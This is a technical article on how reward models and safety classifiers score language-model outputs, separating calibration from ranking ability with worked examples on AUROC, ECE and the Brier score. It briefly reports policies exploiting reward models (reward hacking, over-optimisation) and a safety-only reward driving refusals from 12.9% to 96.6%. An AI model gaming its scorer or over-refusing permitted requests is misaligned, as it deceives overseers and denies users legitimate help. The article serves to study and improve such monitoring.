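# Tracking ranking ability separately from calibration in reward models and safety classifiers

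## What reward models and safety classifiers do with a score

A language model can write millions of answers in a single training run and far more once the public uses it. People can read only a small fraction of them, so developers have a second model give each answer a numerical score. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and a safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Some developers prompt another language model to assign the score. Here, *scorer* means any of these models, and *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, means the language model whose outputs they score.

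A scorer is well calibrated if its scores are at the right level, so that about a fifth of the answers with a harm score of 0.2 are harmful. Its ranking ability is how well its scores put better answers above worse ones, or harmful texts above harmless ones. Training does not produce both equally well, and not every use of a score requires both.

### How a scorer gets its scale

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model then trains on a prediction of their choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behaviour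 and picked the more harmful reply. A model can also make the comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model R1 from the judgments of an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared each pair of answers four times in random order. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers kept the 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly ahead on average.

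The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training fits this number to the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. It gives the probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

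and the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A gap of 1 between the two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 corresponds to 95%. When the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the loss is large and training moves the scores toward the correct order. Training barely changes the scores when the right answer is already far ahead.

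The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 102 and 101, so this training does not determine what a score of 2 means by itself. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. The comparisons therefore do not directly teach the model whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another.

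Safety classifiers learn from single texts with labels. Besides its helpfulness model, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model this way, on 106,000 prompts with responses that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe". The usual loss is cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and the classifier outputs a probability $p$, the loss is

$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

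Averaged over many similar texts, this loss is lowest when $p$ equals the share of them that are harmful. So cross-entropy does fix a level for the scores, but that level depends on the mix of texts in the training set. Alibaba's Qwen team saw this effect with its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an early experiment in which doubling the proportion of safe examples moved some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". Training sets also differ widely in size. Qwen3Guard was fine-tuned on more than 1.19 million samples, while *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 86,759 for WildGuard and 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma.

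An activation probe is a safety classifier that needs less compute than one that reads text. Its input is the policy's activations, the internal numbers that the policy already computes while processing a prompt, so the only extra compute goes to running a very small model on them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the same cross-entropy loss. Their findings informed the probes that now run in Google's Gemini models.

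### Four uses of a score

Developers train policies on scores. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case. The scorer grades each one, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how far each step can move the policy. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean reward of 0.6 and advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) points out that this relative scoring suits reward models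 well, because they also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

GRPO therefore depends on the order of the rewards within each group, and to some extent on their spacing, but not on their overall level. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.8 or by 0.001, so a meaningless difference between two equally good answers can produce a full-sized update. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group provides no training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model on questions with known answers and found that 57% of the groups had either all eight answers right or all eight wrong, which gave the policy almost no usable signal.

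The absolute level of a score matters when a developer combines it with fixed numbers. The Qwen team first trained a small model with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward, which was 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. In the model's non-reasoning mode, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then switched to a helpfulness score from another reward model, capped at −5 if the response was a refusal and at −10 if it was unsafe. Those caps work only if ordinary helpfulness scores lie above them. If every helpfulness score were lowered by a large enough constant, the scores would still rank the answers in the same order, but the caps would no longer penalize refusals or unsafe responses.

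In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues used it, most often with n = 16, to show crowdworkers better replies than the underlying model usually gave. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest, so changing the level or spacing of the scores has no effect if their order stays the same. Mixing up the tenth and eleventh answers has no effect either.

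If a text scores above a threshold τ, the system refuses, warns or alerts someone. Developers choose τ using a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that its probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation traces. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. A classifier's *operating point* is its threshold together with the resulting false-positive and true-positive rates.

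A fixed threshold depends on both the ranking and the levels of the scores. Harmful texts must score above harmless ones, and because one threshold applies to everyone, this must hold across prompts and users as well as among answers to the same question. Scores must also keep the meaning they had when the developers chose τ, though they need not be true probabilities. A score of 0.3 can work as a threshold even if it corresponds to a 90% chance of harm, as long as that correspondence doesn't change. But if all scores drift upwards together, the false-alarm rate can climb well past 5% while the ranking remains perfect. Some systems use two thresholds. In one of Kramár and colleagues' designs, the probe's score settles the case when it is very low or very high, and the cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to a full language model.

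Averaging scores over many outputs gives an estimate of how good or safe a whole model is. This estimate can be accurate even if the scorer ranks individual outputs badly, because scores that are too high on some answers can cancel scores that are too low on others, but the scores must be at the right level overall. The Qwen team's results show how far apart two scorers can be on this. To avoid grading the model with the classifier used to train it, the team used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model as judges. WildGuard rated 64.7% of the original model's responses safe, and 98.1% after training with the capped reward. The Qwen judge's figures were 47.5% and 86.5%. Both scorers show a large improvement, which is enough for deciding which version to keep. But they differ by more than eleven points on how safe the new model is, so at least one of them is wrong.

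A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no absolute level, so a policy's average score is meaningful only relative to another policy's. Bai and colleagues converted differences between these averages into win rates. On their scale, a lead of 1 point corresponds to about 174 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, which means people prefer the higher-scoring model roughly 73% of the time.

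### A scorer from one model, answers from the next

Developers fit a scorer on outputs that a model has already produced, and the policy later changes. Developers may train it further, filter its answers with best-of-n selection, or replace it with a new model. A *policy shift* is any such change in the kinds of output the policy produces.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in several stages. The first 44,000 all concerned answers from one early model. The team trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on these comparisons and used it for best-of-n selection, which yielded 52,000 comparisons of better answers. They then used policies trained by reinforcement learning, which they updated about once a week for some five weeks. If they had kept the first preference model, it would have been scoring the later policies' answers, which were of a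 kind absent from its training data.

Bai and colleagues retrained the preference model instead, but some of the difficulty remained. Among held-out pairs, the final model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of those from the early model, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of those from the later policies. The researchers took this to mean that good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. That seems likelier than unfamiliarity with the text, since the model had trained on all three kinds of answer, although it had seen the fewest comparisons, 22,000, from the later policies. Both the harder comparisons and the unfamiliar text would have affected a scorer that had never been updated.

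Safety classifiers can start out with a mismatch between their training data and the outputs they score in deployment. Models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the Qwen team used base models, which have no safety training, to generate unsafe responses for Qwen3Guard's training data. The harmful outputs that a deployed classifier has to catch come from a different kind of model.

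Early work treated good calibration as a reason to trust a reward. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and checked how often people had preferred the higher-scoring answer. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data matched the Bradley-Terry curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They concluded that when a policy earns a higher reward, people should prefer it at a predictable rate. They limited this claim to data "on-distribution with the training set", to users who resembled their crowdworkers, and to scores within the range they had checked. Later in the same paper, crowdworkers' preferences for the trained policies did not match what the scores predicted, and Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the discrepancy to the shift in distribution.

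Some developers now design training around the risk that scores become less reliable as the model being trained changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scorer for written critiques that may lose its calibration as the model writing the critiques changes, so the training procedure updates the scorer first at every iteration. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which real quality rises with the score for a while and then falls, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

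Developers test ranking mostly at the start. The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this accuracy can mislead, because during training the reward model grades only *on-policy samples* (outputs from the current policy), which may look quite unlike the benchmark's. Once training is under way, developers tend to watch totals and means. Bai and colleagues followed the policy's score on held-out prompts, and the Qwen team plotted the share of responses that Qwen3Guard rated safe. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends also tracking disagreements among scorers, as well as individual answers that earn an unusually high reward but do badly on independent checks.

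After a policy shift, a scorer can rank the new answers incorrectly even if its average score is still right. Most routine monitoring tracks averages, so it can miss this error.

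## Calibration and ranking ability defined, and how far one implies the other

Suppose a safety classifier has scored 100 outputs, 20 at each of the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An expert then reads each output and gives it a *reference label*, a trusted judgement recorded as 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The expert finds 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 harmful outputs at the five scores, from lowest to highest, for a total of 50. At each score, the fraction of outputs that are harmful equals the score. We call this classifier the *calibrated scorer*.

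Three other scorers, each with 100 outputs of which 50 are harmful, are useful for comparison:

- The *shuffled scorer* gives the same scores, 20 of each, but 10 of the 20 outputs at every score are harmful.
- The *constant scorer* gives every output a score of 0.5.
- The *halved scorer* gives each output half of what the calibrated scorer gives it.

In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the score of output $i$, $y_i$ is its reference label and $N$ is the number of outputs. $S$ and $Y$ are the score and label of an output picked at random.

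### Calibration

*Mean calibration* is the weakest requirement. The average score must equal the average label:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

The calibrated, shuffled and constant scorers all meet this condition, since their average score and the share of harmful outputs are both 0.5. The halved scorer's average is 0.25, which is 25 percentage points below the actual share.

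*Full calibration* applies the same requirement at each score separately. Among the outputs with score $s$, the average label must be $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs.}$$

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for probability forecasts of any yes-or-no event, from spam to solar flares. Averaging the definition over all scores gives mean calibration, so a fully calibrated scorer always has the right average score. People can therefore estimate how common a class is by averaging a calibrated classifier's probabilities, as Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. Moreo adds that calibration is relative to a particular data distribution, and that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when that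 distribution changes.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so in practice developers group similar scores into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score $\bar s_b$ and the mean label $\bar y_b$ in each bin $b$, weighted by the number of outputs $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar s_b\big|.$$

With one bin per score, the calibrated scorer has an ECE of 0. The shuffled scorer's gaps are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.24. But if a developer put all 100 outputs in a single bin, the shuffled scorer's ECE would also be 0, because with one bin ECE measures only mean calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer other measures for this reason, and quote a review's claim that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

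The *calibration slope* needs no bins. It is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the label from the score:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,Y)}{\text{Var}(S)}.$$

For any fully calibrated scorer whose scores vary, the slope is 1, because the average label rises exactly as fast as the score. It is 0 for the shuffled scorer and 2 for the halved one. The constant scorer has no slope, since its scores have no spread. A slope of 1 is not proof of full calibration, though. Subtracting 0.05 from each of the calibrated scorer's scores would leave the slope at 1 and make every score wrong. (Medical statisticians usually compute the slope on the log-odds scale, where the ideal value is also 1.)

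### Ranking ability

Statisticians call ranking ability *discrimination*. For harmful and harmless outputs the usual measure is AUROC. It is the chance that a random harmful output, with score $S_1$, scores above a random harmless one, with score $S_0$, where a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0).$$

The calibrated scorer rates 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, which make 2,500 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The harmful output scores higher in 1,880 pairs and ties in 340. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,880 + 170)/2,500 = 0.82. The shuffled and constant scorers both get 0.5, the same as guessing.

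The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Lowering a classifier's threshold from its highest value to its lowest traces a curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and the area under that curve equals the probability above.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The halved scorer keeps the same order as the calibrated one, so it also has an AUROC of 0.82. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives a more drastic example with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised against advanced surgery.

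AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of harmful outputs. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models will fail, cites this as an advantage when comparing data sets with different proportions. Calibration does depend on this proportion. Suppose the policy becomes safer, so that the expert now finds 50 harmful outputs and 500 harmless ones, and the scores within each group are distributed as they were for the calibrated scorer. A random harmful output still scores higher than a random harmless one 82% of the time. But the average score is 0.37, while only 9% of the outputs are harmful, and only 47% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are harmful.

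This kind of change, in which the classes become more or less common but look the same as before, is called label shift. It is an easy one to correct. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula, in which $p$ is the old share of harmful outputs, $q$ is the new one and $s$ is the old score:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{\frac{q}{p}\,s}{\frac{q}{p}\,s + \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-s)}.$$

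With $p$ = 0.5 and $q$ = 1/11, the formula correctly changes a score of 0.9 to 0.47. It requires knowing the new share, but no labels for individual outputs. It fails if the harmful outputs themselves have changed, for example because the policy has started to produce a subtler kind of harm.

### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together. It is the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better:

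$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. If each bin $b$ holds a single score $s_b$, and $\bar y$ is the overall share of harmful outputs, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(s_b - \bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

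Reliability is a squared version of ECE. It is 0 for a fully calibrated scorer and, despite its name, grows as calibration gets worse. Resolution measures how much the share of harmful outputs varies across scores. A scorer that cannot separate harmful outputs from harmless ones has a resolution of 0. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is, and in this example it is always 0.25.

| Scorer | Mean score | ECE | Slope | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
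|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.0825 | 0.08 | 0.2525 |

Halving the scores changes only the reliability term, and replacing them all with 0.5 changes only the resolution term. Shuffling them changes both. The scorer loses its resolution of 0.08, and its reliability term rises by 0.08 because its scores are still confident but no longer related to the outcomes. Its Brier score is then worse than if it had scored everything 0.5.

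The constant scorer cannot rank at all, and the halved scorer ranks as well as the calibrated one, yet their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.25 and 0.2525. Something similar happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four forecasts of whether a solar flare of a certain strength would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a Brier score of 0.184, and Trinity College Dublin's had 0.193. The Korean forecast was better calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.007 against Dublin's 0.034, but it was worse at telling flare days from quiet ones, with a discrimination term of 0.035 against 0.052. Someone choosing by Brier score would pick the Korean forecast for its better calibration, despite its weaker ranking, although calibration is usually easier to fix afterwards.

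Resolution and AUROC usually move together, but Murphy's resolution does not depend on the direction of the ranking. If the harmful counts in the example were 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2, the scorer would rank backwards, with an AUROC of 0.18, and its resolution would still be 0.08. The error would appear in the reliability term, which would be 0.32. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a newer version that avoids this problem by replacing the bins with the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels. When harm rates fall as scores rise, that curve is a flat line, so the discrimination term is 0.

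### How far calibration guarantees a correct order

Mean calibration does not guarantee ranking ability. Moving scores from one output to another can change the ranking, but it leaves the average score and the average label unchanged. With 20 outputs at each of the five scores and 50 harmful outputs in total, the average score matches the average label however the harmful outputs are distributed. AUROC can range from 0.02, if the harmful outputs are concentrated at the lowest scores, to 0.98, if they are concentrated at the highest. A test of the mean residual, the average of score minus label, would pass in both cases.

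Full calibration is a much stronger condition. Pick two outputs independently, with scores $S$ and $S'$. If the scorer is fully calibrated, the chance that the one with score $S$ is harmful and the other harmless is $S(1-S')$. Averaged over all pairs, that chance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall share of harmful outputs, often called the base rate. AUROC is the part of this total in which the harmful output has the higher score, plus half the ties:

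$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[S(1-S')\big(\mathbf{1}\{S>S'\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\{S=S'\}\big)\Big]}{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side contains no labels because full calibration determines how often items with each score are harmful. Tasche calls the result the *implied* AUC.

The formula has a simpler form. Every pair can come up in either order, and since $S(1-S') - S'(1-S) = S - S'$, averaging over the two orders leaves

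$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|S - S'|}{4\,p(1-p)}.$$

So the AUROC of a fully calibrated scorer depends only on the base rate and the average difference between two randomly drawn scores. In the example, the calibrated scorer's average difference is 0.32 and $4p(1-p)$ is 1, which gives 0.82 again. The constant scorer's average difference is 0, which gives 0.5.

At a given base rate, a scorer can therefore stay fully calibrated and lose ranking ability only if its scores bunch together. If the ranking gets worse while the scores stay as spread out as before, as with the shuffled scorer, full calibration must have failed somewhere, and a check at each score level can find the failure. The base rate must be fixed because AUROC also depends on it. If the typical difference between scores stays at 0.1 while the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, the AUROC of a fully calibrated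 scorer falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) therefore goes too far in calling calibration and discriminative ability "fully orthogonal properties". Its two examples correctly show that either property can fail alone. A constant scorer can be perfectly calibrated but is unable to rank. A scorer that gives every harmless case slightly less than 0.5 and every harmful case slightly more ranks perfectly, but its scores are far from the true rates of 0 and 1. The examples leave out the dependence described above, since the calibrated scorer in the first example has no spread in its scores.

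How large must the calibration error be when ranking fails? Take a scorer whose average is right and whose AUROC is lower than its implied AUROC by an amount $\Delta$. The same algebra shows that

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; 2\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

provided each bin holds a single score. For the shuffled scorer $\Delta$ is 0.32, so its ECE has to be at least 0.16, and it is in fact 0.24. But when harm is rare, $p(1-p)$ is tiny and the guarantee is weak. Consider 10,000 outputs of which 100 are harmful. A calibrated scorer gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.09, and 90 of those are harmful. It gives the other 9,000 a score of about 0.001, and 10 of those are harmful. Its AUROC is 0.90. Now let the harmful outputs spread evenly, 10 in the small group and 90 in the large one. AUROC drops to 0.50 and the average is still right, yet ECE is only 0.016, a figure that most people would read as excellent calibration.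 The slope drops from 1 to 0.

This makes the slope (or a direct measurement of AUROC) a much better warning sign than ECE for safety classifiers, whose inputs are mostly harmless. A stable estimate of either requires enough labelled harmful outputs, and at a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten harmful ones.

A developer can compute the implied AUROC from scores alone, but it cannot work as a label-free monitor of ranking ability. The shuffled scorer gives the same set of scores as the calibrated scorer, so its implied AUROC is also 0.82, while its real AUROC is 0.50. An example from Tasche points to the same weakness. He used eight methods to rescale a scorer's probabilities from a setting in which 1% of cases were positive to one in which 5% were. Seven of them brought the average to 0.05 or almost exactly there, but the implied AUROC ranged from 0.80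 to 0.95. The methods all adjust the same underlying score without reversing its order, so these values cannot all be correct. Without labels, a developer cannot tell which one is correct by checking that the average matches.

For a reward model, the argument applies to pairs of answers. Training on comparisons leaves the absolute level of the scores undetermined, so the natural thing to calibrate is the gap between two scores. The reward model is calibrated in this sense if people prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(|r - r'|)$, the curve against which Bai and colleagues checked theirs. Its share of correctly ordered pairs is then the average of that expression:

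$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(|r - r'|)\big].$$

A perfectly calibrated reward model ranks 73% of answer pairs correctly if the reward gap in every pair is 1, but only 55% if every gap is 0.2. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs are included. Small gaps are also a practical problem in GRPO, which turns even tiny reward differences into full-sized updates.

### Why recalibration cannot repair the order

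Developers usually correct a badly calibrated classifier's scores without changing the classifier, by fitting an adjustment on fresh labelled examples. Platt scaling passes the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(as+b)$, and fits $a$ and $b$. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits (its raw outputs) by a single number $T$ before they become probabilities. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function.

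Any strictly increasing correction $\phi$ preserves the order of scores, because $\phi(s) > \phi(s')$ exactly when $s > s'$. It therefore can't fix a wrongly ordered pair or change AUROC. Platt scaling is strictly increasing when $a$ is positive, and so is temperature scaling for a classifier with two classes. Isotonic regression is a partial exception, since it can give neighbouring scores the same value, which creates ties and can change AUROC slightly. It still never puts a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one.

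The same holds for reward models. Dividing all rewards by $T$ changes the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another, which can correct over- or under-confidence, but best-of-n sampling still selects the same answers.

Recalibration fully corrects the halved scorer, since doubling its scores recovers the calibrated scorer. For the shuffled scorer, the best an increasing correction can do is set every score to 0.5. This lowers ECE from 0.24 to 0 and improves the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.25, but the result is the constant scorer, which ranks no better than before. ECE no longer indicates a problem, and the only sign left in the scores is that they don't vary. A developer who routinely recalibrates after each policy update could erase the evidence of a ranking failure without noticing.

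*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a framework for diagnosing classifiers, describes discrimination, or ranking ability, as harder to fix than calibration. In its comparison, logistic regression and support vector machines, two older and simpler methods, produced well-calibrated probabilities but placed between 15th and 17th on AUROC. The paper recommends spending calibration effort on models that already rank well, because they need only the easier fix.

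Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested how much recalibration helps in practice. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Ideally, it is more confident in every answer it would get right than in any it would get wrong. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could then answer the 80% of questions on which it is most confident and make no mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot measured how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal at every level of abstention, and called the shortfall the selective-classification gap. They proved that the gap is at most the sum of several terms, including terms for label noise, the limits of the model and errors in the ranking.

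They trained three image classifiers of different sizes and compared the raw confidence scores with temperature-scaled ones. Calibration here concerns the classifier's confidence in its own answer, which ECE compares with how often the answer is right. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but barely changed the gap. The result held on two more image datasets, one of which contains photographs of 196 types of car. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same work, concludes that "temperature scaling improves calibration but not ranking".

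Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a language model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which they tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without closing the gap, while averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the model improved both. The 12-billion-parameter version also had a smaller gap, 0.082 compared with 0.107 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This part of the study is small, and the researchers call it preliminary. It also covers only multiple-choice answers, where confidence is easy to measure, and no reward models. But the part of the result about order depends little on the experiments, because with two classes it follows from algebra.

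With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs the model is more confident about. This is because confidence in the top answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers, and temperature affects different divisions differently. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. At $T = 1$ the model is 57.6% confident on one input and 51.2% on another. At $T = 3$ the figures are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the order has reversed. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 523 image classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* and found that temperature scaling sometimes changed AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect is inherently small, since a swap needs a finely tuned pattern of logits. A safety classifier with only the classes "safe" and "unsafe" is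 not affected.

Improving the ranking requires information that the score does not contain. Suppose the constant scorer gives 0.5 to 100 outputs, 50 about chemistry and 50 about cooking, and that 40 of the chemistry outputs and 10 of the cooking outputs are harmful. The score matches the overall rate of harm but is too low for chemistry and too high for cooking. Correcting each topic separately gives scores of 0.8 for chemistry and 0.2 for cooking, which raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.8. *Multicalibration* generalizes this idea by requiring a scorer to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall. The more finely those groups separate harmful from harmless outputs, the harder it is for a scorer to be calibrated within them and still rank poorly.

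Rabanser and Papernot looked for such unused information. They trained a small second network to predict, from an image classifier's internal features, whether the classifier would be wrong. On CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, this network predicted errors considerably better than the classifier's own confidence did, and temperature scaling did not change this. The classifier's confidence ranked its predictions poorly even though its features made a better ranking possible. For an ensemble of five classifiers, the second network improved very little on the ensemble's own confidence.

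### Other uses of the word

Not every paper that calibrates a reward does so in the sense defined above. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the *calibrated reward* of an answer as the chance that it scores higher than a fresh answer to the same prompt from a given policy $\pi$:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big).$$

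This is the answer's quantile among the policy's answers to the same prompt. An answer that outscores 90% of the policy's other attempts gets 0.9, whether its raw reward was 2 or 200. Balashankar and colleagues use the transformation to train policies for best-of-n sampling, and report that it reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. The transformation preserves the order of answers to the same prompt but can change the order across prompts. For example, two answers with a raw reward of 2 get very different quantiles if 2 is high for one prompt and low for the other.

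This definition doesn't use reference labels. If no two answers tie, the quantiles of the policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every reward model, good or bad. Even a reward model that assigned scores at random would produce a "calibrated reward" with that distribution and an average of 0.5.

"Calibration" can also be used to refer to ranking. In their conclusion, Rabanser and Papernot call the part of the gap that comes from wrong ordering "ranking (calibration) error", although their experiments show that better calibration can leave this part unchanged. When a paper reports that a scorer is calibrated, it could therefore mean the scorer's average, its error at each score, its quantiles or even its ranking, and readers can tell which only from the formula the paper used.

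## Which outputs are ranked against which

AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative output, so it depends on which outputs are in the test set. The two outputs in a pair may answer the same prompt or different prompts, and may come from one policy or two. A scorer can order one kind of pair well and another badly, and which kind matters depends on how the score is used. GRPO and best-of-n sampling compare answers to a single prompt. A safety filter or a review queue compares outputs across all users' prompts, and only the highest scores lead to action. A developer choosing between two models compares their average scores.

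### Answers to the same prompt and to different prompts

Suppose a scorer rates ten answers to an easy maths question and ten to a hard one. Eight of the easy question's answers are right, compared with two of the hard question's. The scorer's output depends only on how hard the question is, so every answer to the easy question gets 1 and every answer to the hard one gets 0.

The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. In 64 of them, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, and the scorer orders all of these correctly. In 4 pairs the questions are swapped, and the scorer orders all of these incorrectly. The other 32 pairs each contain two answers to the same question, which tie, and each tie counts as half. The *pooled* AUROC, computed over all the answers together, is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80. Within each question it is 0.5, so best-of-n sampling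 with this scorer would be no better than picking an answer at random.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.32, the within-prompt term is 0.5 and the between-prompt term is 64/68, or about 0.94. Any score that depends on the prompt alone has a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all the answers to a prompt tie.

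In real test sets $\lambda$ is usually much smaller. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions like the two above, the difficulty-only scorer still has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.64% of the pairs share a question. If the scorer learned to order every question's answers perfectly but did no better across questions, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.803. With one answer per question, a common test design, $\lambda$ is 0 and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well the scorer orders answers to the same question.

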